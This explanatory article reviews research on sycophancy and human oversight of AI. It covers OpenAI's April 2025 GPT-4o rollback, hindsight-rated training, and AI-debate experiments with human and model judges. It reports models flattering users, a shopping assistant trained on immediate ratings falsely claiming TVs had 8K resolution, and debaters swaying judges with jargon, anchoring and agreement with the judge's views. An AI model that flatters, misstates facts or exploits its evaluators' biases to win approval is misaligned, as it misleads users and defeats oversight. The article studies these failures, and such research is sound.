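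OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

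OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but in OpenAI's early assessment, together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI did not measure how much each change contributed, so the case doesn't prove that the user ratings were the main cause. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on the company's forum, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

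Before release, standard evaluations looked fine, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI's release checks didn't include a test for it. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' unease, which it later called the wrong decision.

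A trial with users was unlikely to catch this fault, because a model that learns to please users at the expense of their interests will score better in a trial that measures whether users are pleased. The testers did better because they judged the model by how it ought to behave, although they couldn't say precisely what was wrong.

OpenAI then promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when user trials look good, and to give more weight to hands-on testing. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy and an early trial for users who want to give direct feedback. These changes add other judges to the release process, but OpenAI did not say it would stop training on users' approval.

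### Rating an answer after seeing its consequences

Researchers still regard flattery and persuasion as a problem for RLHF. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that human evaluators often prefer flattering or persuasive answers to truthful ones. One proposed remedy is to delay the rating until the rater can see the outcome.

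Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) explain in *RLHS* why delaying the rating should help. When people rate advice immediately, they have to predict how it will turn out, and the advice can influence that prediction. A shopping assistant that exaggerates a television's features makes the customer expect a good purchase, and so gets a good rating. In their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, a language model simulates what happens after the customer acts on the advice, and the rater sees this outcome before giving a rating. The simulator isn't given the conversation, so exaggeration can't make the outcome look better.

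The researchers tested the method on small models that gave advice about shopping, restaurants and university courses. In the shopping task, the assistant could see a table of each product's features, but the customer could not. A larger language model played the customer, the rater and the simulator. The researchers gave a score of 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product without the feature the customer needed. For a suitable product, they divided the price of the cheapest suitable option by the price paid, so a customer who paid $500 when the cheapest was $400 scored 0.8.

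As training on immediate ratings continued, satisfaction rose while the true score fell below zero. In one example, a customer needed a TV with 8K resolution, and the assistant falsely claimed that two of the three TVs had it. The assistant trained with hindsight correctly said that none did. The restaurant and course advisers trained on immediate ratings also became more satisfying and less useful.

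The researchers then recruited 200 people to shop with one of two assistants. Participants rated the assistant after deciding whether to buy. Those who bought something learned whether it met their needs and could then return it. Finally, everyone rated the assistant again.

| | Assistant trained on immediate ratings | Assistant trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
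| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True score of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

People were about equally satisfied with both assistants before learning the outcome, so a developer who collected only those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the one that gave better advice. For the assistant trained on immediate ratings, satisfaction before the outcome had no detectable correlation with the true score.

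The main criticism of Wen and colleagues' study does not apply here, because the assistant always had the correct information and still learned to misstate it. The immediate raters had no way to check its claims. In the corrected run by Chandna and colleagues, both the model and its judge had the full passage, and accuracy rose. The setups differ in many other ways, but together they suggest that a judge's ability to check claims matters more than whether the model knows the truth.

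Training on approval worsened some faults more than others. On TrustLLM, a set of tests unrelated to shopping, one measure of sycophancy rose only from 68.5% to 70.0% after training on immediate ratings, and fell to 66.7% after training with hindsight. Training with hindsight more clearly improved average scores on questions that test for invented facts, from 0.44 to 0.50. The harm in the shopping task came mainly from false claims about products rather than from compliments.

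Liang and colleagues published the study in the proceedings of ACL, a computational linguistics conference, in July 2026. A language model supplied all the training ratings, so the study doesn't show how the method would work if people supplied them. The human shoppers also chose their questions from a short menu and received answers the researchers had generated in advance.

Liang and colleagues say the method works even with an imperfect simulator, because the assistant can't influence the simulated outcome by making it sound better. But the assistant does influence what the customer buys, so if the simulator overrated a product, training could still reward the assistant for recommending it. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that advice with complicated long-term consequences would need more elaborate simulations.

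Hindsight also helps most when the rater's standard stays the same. A customer who wanted 8K resolution before the conversation still wants it afterwards, so they can judge the advice by its outcome. A conversation about assisted suicide might change the rater's standard. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments with moral chatbots, people kept most of their new outlook for at least two weeks. If they had rated the chatbot's advice then, they would have judged its results partly by values they had picked up from it.

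## Human judges of debates between AI systems

Hindsight helps a rater only after the advice has had its effects. Debate can catch bad advice earlier by rewarding a second AI system for pointing out flaws in the advice before the judge decides.

### The game and its central assumption

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a game for two AI systems and a human judge. Both systems see a question and state their answers. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and the judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and developers train both systems to win. After training, developers can use a system's opening answer without running the rest of the debate.

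"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a person who asks two AI systems where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska, and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks, and if Alice has no answer to that, he wins. The debate doesn't cover beaches or prices. But if Alice is good at predicting which objections will work, her choice of the passport is evidence that her other objections would have failed too. The judge can therefore learn something from a short debate between strong debaters about the arguments neither of them made.

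The proposal depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If this is true, the best way to win is to tell the truth convincingly, and training should push both systems towards honesty. If it is false, the same training makes them skilled at lying. Irving and colleagues treated the claim as something to test in each setting, and they admitted that training an AI system to be convincing sounds dangerous.

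Irving and colleagues tried an informal debate with people. The debaters could see a photograph of a cat or a dog, but the judge could not. Each debater could reveal one pixel. Suppose Alice truthfully says that a spot is the cat's green eye, and Bob says it is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of a narrow rectangle around the spot. Bob has to keep inventing details until he makes a claim that a single pixel can disprove. Irving and colleagues found it extremely difficult to lie in this game, though they left formal experiments for later.

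"AI safety via debate" reports a formal experiment with a machine judge, a small neural network that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. The network was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won on 88.9% of the images. Debate therefore removed most of the network's errors. The errors on random pixels were fairly scattered, but the successful lies clustered on a few digits. It was easy to convince the network that a 5 was an 8 or that a 4 was a 9.

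### What the theory proves

A polynomial-time judge is a program whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, which is the usual standard for a feasible computation. Let *H* be such a judge, *q* a question, *x* a statement by Alice and *y* a reply by Bob. If Alice speaks alone, she can establish a "yes" answer only if some statement of hers passes the judge's check. That covers NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. With one reply from Bob, the condition for "yes" becomes

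$$\exists x\,\forall y\;\; H(q,x,y)=1,$$

which means that Alice can say something that the judge will accept whatever Bob replies. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of turns can also grow as a power of the question's length, perfect players can settle any problem in PSPACE. This class contains every problem that a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's length, however long the computation takes. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP, though nobody has proved it.

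Counting prime numbers shows how a weak judge can manage this. Suppose Alice claims that there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. She has to split her total, so she says that 15 are at most 50 and 11 are larger. The first figure is right, so Bob challenges the second. Alice splits it again, Bob again challenges the wrong half, and after six splits she is defending the claim that a single number, say 82, is prime. The judge finds that 82 is divisible by 2, so Bob wins. For a range of a billion numbers, about 30 splits would be enough. The judge only has to check some additions and test one number.

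According to the theorem, each problem in PSPACE has some polynomial-time judge with which debate works. The theorem doesn't show that debate works with whatever judge is available, and developers can't choose a different human mind for each question. The judge in the theorem is also a fixed program, so Alice's tone of voice can't affect it any more than it could affect a proof checker. In the prime-counting game, the dispute always ends at a step that this program can check, such as whether 82 is prime, but a dispute about assisted suicide may never reach a step that simple.

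Irving and colleagues also assumed that debaters have unlimited computing power. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed debates in which the honest side has the higher expected payoff even when its own computing time is limited. Later theoretical work deals with obfuscated arguments, which are so tangled that the honest side cannot find the flaw.

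### A call to test the judges

Irving and colleagues worried most about belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already agrees with its conclusion. If one system opens with a falsehood that the judge believes, the other may need premises that both systems accept and the judge doesn't. The researchers also thought that even someone convinced by the cats and dogs example could easily doubt that debate would work for complex moral questions. They suggested choosing a subject on which people's unaided answers are biased and measuring whether longer debates reduce the bias. They also suggested asking for the judge's opinion after different statements. If the opinion still swings towards whoever spoke last at the end of the debate, the method isn't working.

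Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, argued that such questions are about people and that most AI researchers lack the training to answer them. They proposed experiments with people as the debaters, so that research on judges would not have to wait for better AI. They also expected debate to improve the verdicts of judges who give up a bias once someone points it out, but to worsen those of judges who enjoy hearing their bias confirmed, because these judges would reward debaters for confirming it. Debate would then work for judges above some threshold of ability and fail for those below it, although Irving and Askell called this only an intuition. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes an OpenAI team's work during the second half of 2019 on the related problem of how people without expertise can get correct and helpful answers from experts.

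### Questions about a text the judge cannot see

Irving and colleagues had suggested using debaters who know more than the judge to stand in for debaters who are cleverer. Researchers can easily do this with reading-comprehension questions by showing a long text to the debaters and hiding it from the judge. An answer key provides the ground truth.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews the early experiments, whose results depended heavily on the design. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues tested one- and two-turn debates on hard questions from QuALITY, a collection of questions about long texts. These debates, without full access to the information, did not make human judges more accurate.

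Julian Michael and colleagues (2023) gave the debaters a text that the judge could not see. Judges did better with debate than with consultancy, in which a single AI system or person argues for one assigned answer, right or wrong, and the judge can ask questions. A judge who always believes the consultant will score 50% if the assigned answer is right half the time. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) also hid the text from the judge and used language models as debaters. Debate substantially helped both human judges and weaker language models acting as judges, and making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate.

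That last result is encouraging after so many experiments in which persuasive AI systems misled people. Both sides of a debate can become more persuasive, but here the extra skill seems to have helped the debater defending the true answer more than its opponent. However, debaters in experiments of this kind could cite verified quotations. Like the pixel in the photograph game, a verified quotation can mislead through selection, but a debater can't invent it. When Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested language models as judges on tasks without a hidden text, debate did not consistently beat asking the judge directly.

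### Claims about COVID-19

People who judge AI answers often already have opinions on the subject, and experiments that use a story they haven't read don't test the effect of those opinions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) therefore recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge whether claims about the disease were true. One claim, for example, was about whether homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. The 121 claims came from a collection that experts had checked against scientific articles.

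In the debates, two copies of GPT-4o argued for "true" and "false" over three rounds, citing sources, and the judge could question both. In consultancy, one copy argued for an assigned answer. The researchers analysed 448 sessions of each kind.

| Judges | Correct before → after debate | Correct before → after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
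| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate raised accuracy by about seven points for both mainstream judges and sceptics. Rahman and colleagues stress that mainstream judges benefited most, because their final accuracy was 15.2 points higher with debate than with consultancy. For sceptics, the difference was 4.7 points, which could be due to chance. But the two groups differ here because consultancy lowered mainstream judges' accuracy and apparently raised sceptics' accuracy.

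A breakdown of the consultancy sessions shows how much a lone adviser could do.

| Judge's first answer | Answer the consultant argued for | Sessions | Judges correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 135 | 89.6% |
| Right | Wrong | 140 | 49.3% |
| Wrong | Right | 83 | 74.7% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 90 | 18.9% |

Half the judges who began with the right answer abandoned it when the consultant argued against it. Among mainstream judges, 39.5% kept it, compared with 60.9% of sceptics. Overall, the consultant won the judge over in 84% of sessions when it argued for the right answer and 63% when it argued for the wrong one. In debate, the side arguing for the wrong answer won only 30% of the time.

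Debate did better than consultancy mostly because fewer judges abandoned right answers. Among judges who began with a right answer but little confidence in it, 40.7% gave it up after consultancy and 11.8% after debate. Judges who began with a wrong answer corrected it at similar rates under both procedures, whatever their initial confidence.

The judges' confidence was also more informative after debate than after consultancy, in which they listened to a single adviser. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a person's stated confidence and the result, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better, and someone who always claims to be 50% sure scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debate. After consultancy they scored 0.335, which is worse than if they had always claimed to be 50% sure.

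### Debates without a hidden text

The 2026 study by Carro and colleagues is a harder test, because the debaters had no secret text to quote from. The researchers wrote 100 questions about ten scientific and technological developments, including nuclear fusion, supersonic aircraft and mirror-image molecules. Each question offered a true statement and a false one. Claude Opus 4.5 argued for both, taking three turns of at most 100 words for each side.

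The judges were English speakers recruited online, and the researchers told them not to look anything up. The judges first said what they believed about the general topic, then chose between the two specific statements and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. After reading the debate, they chose again. The researchers kept the numbers of judges with true and false general beliefs roughly equal. They collected 507 human judgments across five experiments.

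In one debate, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s and so held back an existing market. The false one was that the government had funded exploratory research and then concluded that such flights weren't viable. The debater defending the true statement cited Concorde and a ban in 1973. The other replied that nobody can ban something that doesn't functionally exist. Someone who remembers Concorde will know this reply is wrong, but a judge who has never heard of it can only compare two confident accounts.

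| Procedure | Judges | Correct before | Correct after | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 58.2 → 67.9 |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.25% | 48.75% | 57.4 → 73.4 |
| Debate, then a different question on the same topic | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | 53.1 → 57.1 |

After the debates, 19 judges switched from the wrong statement to the right one and four switched the other way. The improvement was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests (*p* = 0.028). These judges' initial accuracy was below the 50% expected from guessing, so it might have risen if they had simply answered again. But random switching would have produced roughly three corrections for every two new mistakes, and the actual ratio was almost five to one.

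The pattern that Rahman and colleagues found appears here too. About a fifth of judges moved from wrong to right under each procedure, but 22.5% moved from right to wrong after consultancy, compared with 4.3% after debate. This is better evidence for debate than the nine-point gap in final accuracy, which could easily arise by chance in samples of this size. Consultancy judges could question the consultant, whereas debate judges only read a transcript, so being able to ask questions did not make up for the lack of an opposing debater.

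Judges with a false general belief improved most, from 20.0% to 44.4%, while those with a true one improved from 61.7% to 70.2%. Neither change is statistically reliable on its own, and the judges with a false belief had more room to improve because they started lower.

### What confidence can tell a developer

Consultancy raised average confidence by 16 points while accuracy fell slightly, so the judges' confidence alone would not have shown that debate was the better procedure. Within the debates, though, confident verdicts were more often right. Carro and colleagues combined the judges in the main debate experiment with those who later discussed their verdicts, and found that 61.3% of verdicts after the debate were right. Among verdicts with a confidence of at least 75, 74.0% were right. At 85 or more, 75.0% were right, but only 27.6% of verdicts reached that level.

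A developer could discard the less confident verdicts and train on the rest. A quarter of the remaining verdicts would still be wrong, and these errors would be the ones judges felt surest about. Judges who were less confident before the debate gained about four points more than the others, but that difference may be due to chance.

The evidence that the benefit of a debate carries over to related questions is weak. After the debate about US policy, for instance, a judge might be asked whether a crash in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. Carro and colleagues conclude that the benefit carried over because the final accuracy of 58.4% almost matches the 57.6% on the question the judges had just read about. But the confidence interval runs from 49% to 67%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing. The interval for the difference between the two experiments runs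 from −15 to +13 points, which is consistent with a large loss as well as with complete transfer.

### Votes and discussions

Irving and colleagues had suggested majority votes as one protection against belief bias. Carro and colleagues tested this by forming 72 groups of three from existing participants in three experiments. The members of each group had read debates on the same question, and the researchers counted their votes. The share of correct decisions rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% afterwards. With votes weighted by confidence, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

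These are the largest gains in the study, but they overstate the benefit of voting, partly because both versions started with very low accuracy. After the debate, weighted voting was right in only two more of the 72 groups than unweighted voting. In the three experiments that supplied the voters, 58.6% of individual verdicts after the debate were right. Voting added about four points to that, and weighting added about three more.

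Discussion did not reliably make judges more accurate, but it did make them more confident. In one experiment, groups of two to four people read a debate and then discussed it in a chat room for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their average confidence rose from 65.8 to 71.1. In another, each person discussed the question with two language models that argued for opposite statements. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which may be chance, and confidence rose from 71.1 to 76.1. A developer who took growing confidence during a discussion as a sign of progress would make the same mistake as with consultancy.

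### When the judge is a language model

Carro and colleagues also collected more than 75,000 decisions from language models that acted as judges. Many of these models could probably have answered correctly without the debates.

| Judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
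| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma, a small open model, were statistically significant. The paper's title contrasts people, who corrected their judgments, with weaker AI models, which didn't. This describes the changes fairly, but all five larger models were still far more accurate after the debate than the human judges. A debate can do little to improve the accuracy of a judge who already knows the answer, and may make it worse.

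To imitate judges with mistaken beliefs, the researchers told some models to hold a false view of the general topic. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 13.1% to 8.1%. Carro and colleagues point out that the instructions asked the models to answer from the assigned perspective but also to change their minds if given strong enough reasons. A model that kept the false view may have just been playing its assigned role. Rahman and colleagues had better results when they gave language models human-like backgrounds and beliefs. These judges reached 78.5% accuracy after debates about COVID-19, compared with 69.8% for ordinary model judges and 70.1% for people.

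Panels of models tended to conform. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, minority judges assigned a true belief gave up the right answer in 16.5% of cases, while those assigned a false belief switched to the right answer in only 8.6%. In panels that mixed different models and backgrounds, minority judges switched to the right answer more often (27.8%) than they gave it up (11.1%). Discussion raised the accuracy of these mixed panels from 58.3% to 64.3%. Forcing three copies of Claude to agree lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%.

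### When four in ten verdicts are wrong

A judge who is right 57.6% of the time is of little use to someone relying on a single debate. Tossing a coin for each of the 92 questions would do at least as well about 9% of the time.

Training uses verdicts differently, because it rewards whatever wins on average over a large number of debates. If judges are right in a share *a* of debates, the honest side wins that share and the dishonest side wins 1 − *a*. Honesty therefore wins more often by

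$$a-(1-a)=2a-1.$$

That is an advantage of about 15 percentage points with the human judges of Carro and colleagues, and about 40 with those of Rahman and colleagues. The same calculation for consultancy, when the consultant argues for the right answer half the time, gives an advantage of about 20 points with the COVID-19 claims and slightly less than zero with the scientific questions. A developer who trained a consultant to persuade judges on those scientific questions would reward it no more for telling the truth than for lying. Training with debate would reward telling the truth more, even with judges who are wrong so often.

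How useful that advantage is depends on how the judge's errors are spread across questions. Suppose one judge has a 58% chance of being right about every question, while another is always right about 58 questions in 100 and always wrong about the other 42. Their average accuracy is the same, but honesty is the better policy on every question only with the first judge. If a debater can recognise the 42 questions the second judge gets wrong, it will learn to lie about them, and will do so more reliably after more debates.

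The results by prior belief suggest that real judges make the second kind of error to some extent. Among judges with a false general belief, the honest side won only 44.4% of the debates, so training on their verdicts alone would have rewarded lying. The overall figure of 57.6% was above half partly because the researchers had chosen a balanced group of judges. If the two groups' accuracies held in general, honesty would win most debates as long as at least 22% of the judges started with the true belief. That condition is easy to meet for beliefs about supersonic aircraft, but not for a misconception that nearly everyone shares.

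The debaters in this experiment also had little opportunity to exploit such errors, because they didn't know what their judges believed and the researchers had not trained them on the judges' verdicts. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their results describe average performance, not the worst case, in which a debater looks for the falsehoods judges are most likely to accept or the rhetoric that best hides them.

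### Debates about questions with no answer key

Carro and colleagues left subjective questions out of the 2026 study because these have no ground truth. Their earlier study, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), used such questions and measured things other than accuracy.

Four language models debated each other on 145 questions, mostly moral dilemmas, to which they had earlier given consistent answers. The judge was a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, rather than a person, so the results are better evidence of what an experimenter can learn from such debates than of how human judges behave.

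The effect of speaking order on the judge can be measured. In some debates, the second speaker saw the first speaker's argument before replying in the same round, and so had the last word. In all but one pairing of models, the judge favoured the second speaker by more than chance could explain. Speaking last doesn't make a moral position correct, so this is a fault in the procedure. In the 2026 study, the debaters wrote their arguments simultaneously to avoid it.

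In the simultaneous debates, each model argued for both positions on every question. A judge who always chose the same position on a given question, whoever defended it, would have given each model exactly half the wins. The strongest debater, GPT-o3, won more than 70%, so some verdicts must have depended on who was arguing, as they would with a human judge who gave the win to the better speaker.

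The models were also more persuasive when they defended positions they had chosen before the debates. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, where a lie is a statement the speaker believes to be false. This would offer only limited reassurance, because a debater with a sincere but mistaken moral view would have the same advantage. A simpler explanation is that the judge, which was also a language model, may have shared many of the debaters' views and so been easier to persuade when they defended positions it already favored.

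When the researchers described a judge whose outlook conflicted with a model's own view, the model often defended the judge's side. Without such a description, it rarely abandoned its view. In the original game, both systems can give the same answer. On a factual question, one of them could still win by pointing to a passage or a pixel that proves the other wrong. But on a moral question, agreeing with the judge may be the safest way to win for both systems, which would leave nobody to present the other side. Assigning positions to the debaters hides this problem.

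Consistency is the hardest of these measurements to interpret. Across the simultaneous debates on a question, the judge chose its most frequent answer 84.5% of the time on average. Because the questions were not factual, the researchers could not check whether that answer was right. The judge may have responded to the merits of the arguments, or it may have already held a view that few arguments could change. The researchers suspect that its prior beliefs mattered a good deal, but they did not ask for its opinion before the debates.

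## Rhetorical tricks in debates about detective stories

Carro and colleagues measured how judges do on average with debaters who had not learned to exploit them. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu and colleagues came closer to the dangerous case, where debaters have learned to do so. They gave one of two AI debaters a rhetorical trick and measured how many extra verdicts that debater won.

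### Four mysteries and four tricks

The debates were about four short detective stories from 5-Minute Mystery, a website where readers vote on which suspects are guilty. In each debate, one side accused the real culprit and the other accused the innocent suspect whom readers had found most suspicious. In "The Diamond Necklace", for example, a wealthy woman's necklace disappears from her bed during a party. The culprit is Fiona Duncan, whose pointed heels leave marks in the carpet. The innocent suspect is Colonel Barrow, whose baggy suit has pockets big enough to hide a necklace.

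The judges read the debate but not the story. Each side spoke three times, first retelling the facts that suited it, then making its accusation, then replying to the other side. The debaters could interpret the evidence but were told not to invent any.

The researchers generated one plain debate for each story. A language model then rewrote one side's accusation and reply using one of four tricks:

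- **Anchoring:** the speaker picks one early fact and keeps measuring everything else against it.
- **Fallacies:** the speaker uses one of seven kinds of bad inference, such as concluding from a single outburst that a man is violent.
- **Jargon:** the speaker describes ordinary facts in legal or technical language, so that a mix-up about the time becomes "a localized temporal inconsistency".
- **Verbosity:** the speaker goes on for longer and adds another supporting reason.

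The other side's words stayed the same. The researchers made two versions of each trick for each side, which gave 4 × (1 + 4 × 2 × 2) = 68 debates.

Having both honest and dishonest debaters use the tricks separates the tricks' influence on judges from the judges' accuracy. A judge impressed by jargon will tend to be right when the honest debater uses it and wrong when the liar does, so average accuracy can hide the effect. Average accuracy hid it here, since judges were right about 51% of the time both with and without the tricks, according to the published counts.

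### How far the verdicts moved

The researchers recruited 400 people online to judge one debate each and paid a small bonus for a correct verdict. They excluded 31 people, nearly all for reading implausibly fast, which left 369 verdicts.

Call the side that spoke first A and the other side B. The researchers fitted the model

$$P(\text{A wins}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta X),$$

where *X* is 1 if A used a trick, −1 if B did and 0 if neither did, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The estimates were α = 0.448 and β = 0.366, so A's predicted share of the verdicts is 69.3% with a trick on its own side and 52.0% with a trick on B's side. Half the difference, 8.6 percentage points, is the average shift towards the side with the trick (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The researchers had preregistered this hypothesis, and the result was statistically significant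 (*p* = 0.002).

None of the four tricks had a significant effect on its own.

| Trick | Shift towards the side using it | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 9.2 points | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Fallacies | 7.1 points | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | 7.2 points | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Verbosity | 11.1 points | −0.8 to 22.3 |

Only about 75 people judged each trick, so the intervals are wide and the study can't show which trick works best. Verbosity is also a less clean test than the others, because the longer argument used more evidence from the same story, and a sensible judge might give weight to an extra reason. The estimates for the other three tricks average about 8 points, so extra reasons probably don't explain the whole shift.

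The raw counts suggest that the tricks may have helped mainly the second speaker, B. The first speaker, A, won 70.8% of verdicts in the plain debates, 66.9% when A used a trick and 49.7% when B used one. But only 72 people judged plain debates, so the 70.8% baseline is imprecise.

The counts also imply that judges were right in about 60% of the debates in which the honest side used a trick, and in about 43% of those in which the liar did. Because liars who used a trick won more often than they lost, training on those verdicts would have rewarded lying. In real training, both debaters could learn the same tricks. None of the 68 debates had tricks on both sides, so the experiment doesn't show whether the effects would cancel out.

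### Speaking first

Judges were right 63% of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The gap was larger in the plain debates, at 75% and 32%. Liu and colleagues interpret this as an advantage for the first speaker.

This comparison can't separate the effect of speaking order from differences between the stories. The honest side spoke first in two of the stories and second in the other two, and the order never changed within a story. Judges who explained their verdicts were right 72% and 66% of the time in the first two stories, and 51% and 29% of the time in the other two, but they may have found the first two easier.

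The website's votes are some evidence that speaking order mattered anyway. Of the readers who voted on the real culprit, 82% and 58% said "guilty" in the two stories where the honest side later spoke first, compared with 66% and 88% in the other two. People with the full text therefore did not find the other two harder. The votes don't settle the question, because a debate can leave out or bury the clue that gives a story away. Carro and colleagues avoided the problem by presenting every debate in both orders.

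The direction of any order effect may also depend on the judge. The language model that judged moral debates in 2025 favoured whoever spoke second. Developers can stop debaters from exploiting either bias by choosing the speaking order at random. This doesn't help against jargon, which a debater can use in any position.

### Judges who noticed the trick

After giving their verdicts, participants said whether they had noticed biased arguing, which the researchers defined as features of style or reasoning that might sway a judge. In debates with a trick, 55% said they had, compared with 49% in debates without one. Only 30% correctly named the side that had used a trick, and 11% also identified the trick.

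The people who correctly named the side using the trick had chosen that side less often than the others had (48% against 63%). They may have resisted the trick because they saw it, or they may have decided against a debater first and called that debater biased afterwards. Either way, they were no better at finding the culprit (52% were right, against 51% of the others). Someone who spots jargon has a reason to ignore it but still doesn't know whether the speaker is right.

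Judges' confidence did not predict their accuracy. Those who rated their confidence at 6 or 7 out of 7 were right less than half the time, and more confident judges were slightly more likely to favor the side that used the trick. In the science debates of Carro and colleagues, by contrast, the most confident verdicts were the most accurate. A developer who kept only confident verdicts would therefore improve accuracy in the science debates but might reduce it in the detective-story debates.

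Familiarity with the particular trick made no detectable difference to whether judges sided with the debater who used it. Judges who knew detective stories well were right 42% of the time, compared with 58% for those who didn't, but this difference was barely statistically significant and was one of many the researchers tested.

### Judges who relied on physical evidence

Liu and colleagues also sorted 242 written explanations by the main reason each judge gave. Judges who relied mainly on physical evidence were right 77% of the time (43 of 56), compared with 46% of the time for the others (86 of 186). Encouraging judges to focus on physical evidence looks like a promising way to help them, and the researchers suggest trying checklists among other aids.

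But most of the difference comes from the necklace story. There, 29 of the 34 judges who cited physical evidence were right, compared with four of the other 16, several of whom were impressed by the colonel's pockets. In a story about a missing quarterback, judges who cited physical evidence were right slightly less often than the rest (63% against 76%). In the remaining two stories, only three judges cited it. Physical evidence helps when the decisive clue is physical, which a judge can't know in advance.

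Relying on physical evidence did not protect judges from the tricks. In debates with a trick, judges who relied on such evidence chose the side the trick favored 69% of the time, at least as often as judges in general.

### What the experiment leaves out

The researchers kept a rewritten debate only if it moved at least one of six language models towards the side with the trick and moved none away, and they regenerated the debates that failed. The 8.6 points therefore measure the effect of tricks that had already worked on at least one model, and ordinary rhetoric may have a smaller effect. In one of the debates that passed, five of the six models had judged the plain version correctly, but all six chose the innocent suspect after his accuser switched to jargon.

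This filter makes the experiment less typical of everyday argument but more like AI training, which also keeps whatever wins. The experiment selected for winning only very weakly, though, because the researchers told the debaters which tricks to use and no debater learned from the human verdicts. It can't show whether a system trained on millions of verdicts would find better tricks or learn that honest argument wins more often.

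A more serious limitation is that the honest debater couldn't respond to the tricks. Its words stayed fixed, so it never pointed out that the jargon was empty or that one outburst doesn't make a man violent. Debate is supposed to protect the judge through such replies. The study shows that judges can be swayed, which is weaker than its title's claim that debate itself is compromised.

Judges gave the correct verdict in only 51% of the plain debates, so the honest debater had almost no advantage for the tricks to remove. In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, judges of COVID-19 claims were correct 70% of the time, but nobody has tested whether these tricks would have swayed them as much.

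All four mysteries also had a known solution. On a moral question, judges would have no heel marks to look for.

### Why more judges may not help

One remedy for unreliable judges is to ask several and take a vote, which raised the accuracy of the human verdicts collected by Carro and colleagues. The mathematical case for voting is the Condorcet jury theorem, which assumes two options and judges who are equally competent, more likely right than wrong, and independent of one another (*Bridging Dependence*, 2026).

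If each of *N* judges is right with probability *p*, and *N* is odd, the probability that the majority is right is

$$P(N,p)=\sum_{k=(N+1)/2}^{N}\binom{N}{k}\,p^k(1-p)^{N-k}.$$

The sum is the probability that more than half the judges are right. *Accord* (2026), which designs juries for settling disputes on a blockchain, uses this formula and notes that when *p* is below one half, larger panels are more likely to be wrong. Suppose judges are normally right 60% of the time, and a trick they are all susceptible to lowers this to 45%.

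| Number of judges | Majority right without the trick | Majority right with the trick |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 45% |
| 11 | 75% | 37% |
| 101 | 98% | 16% |

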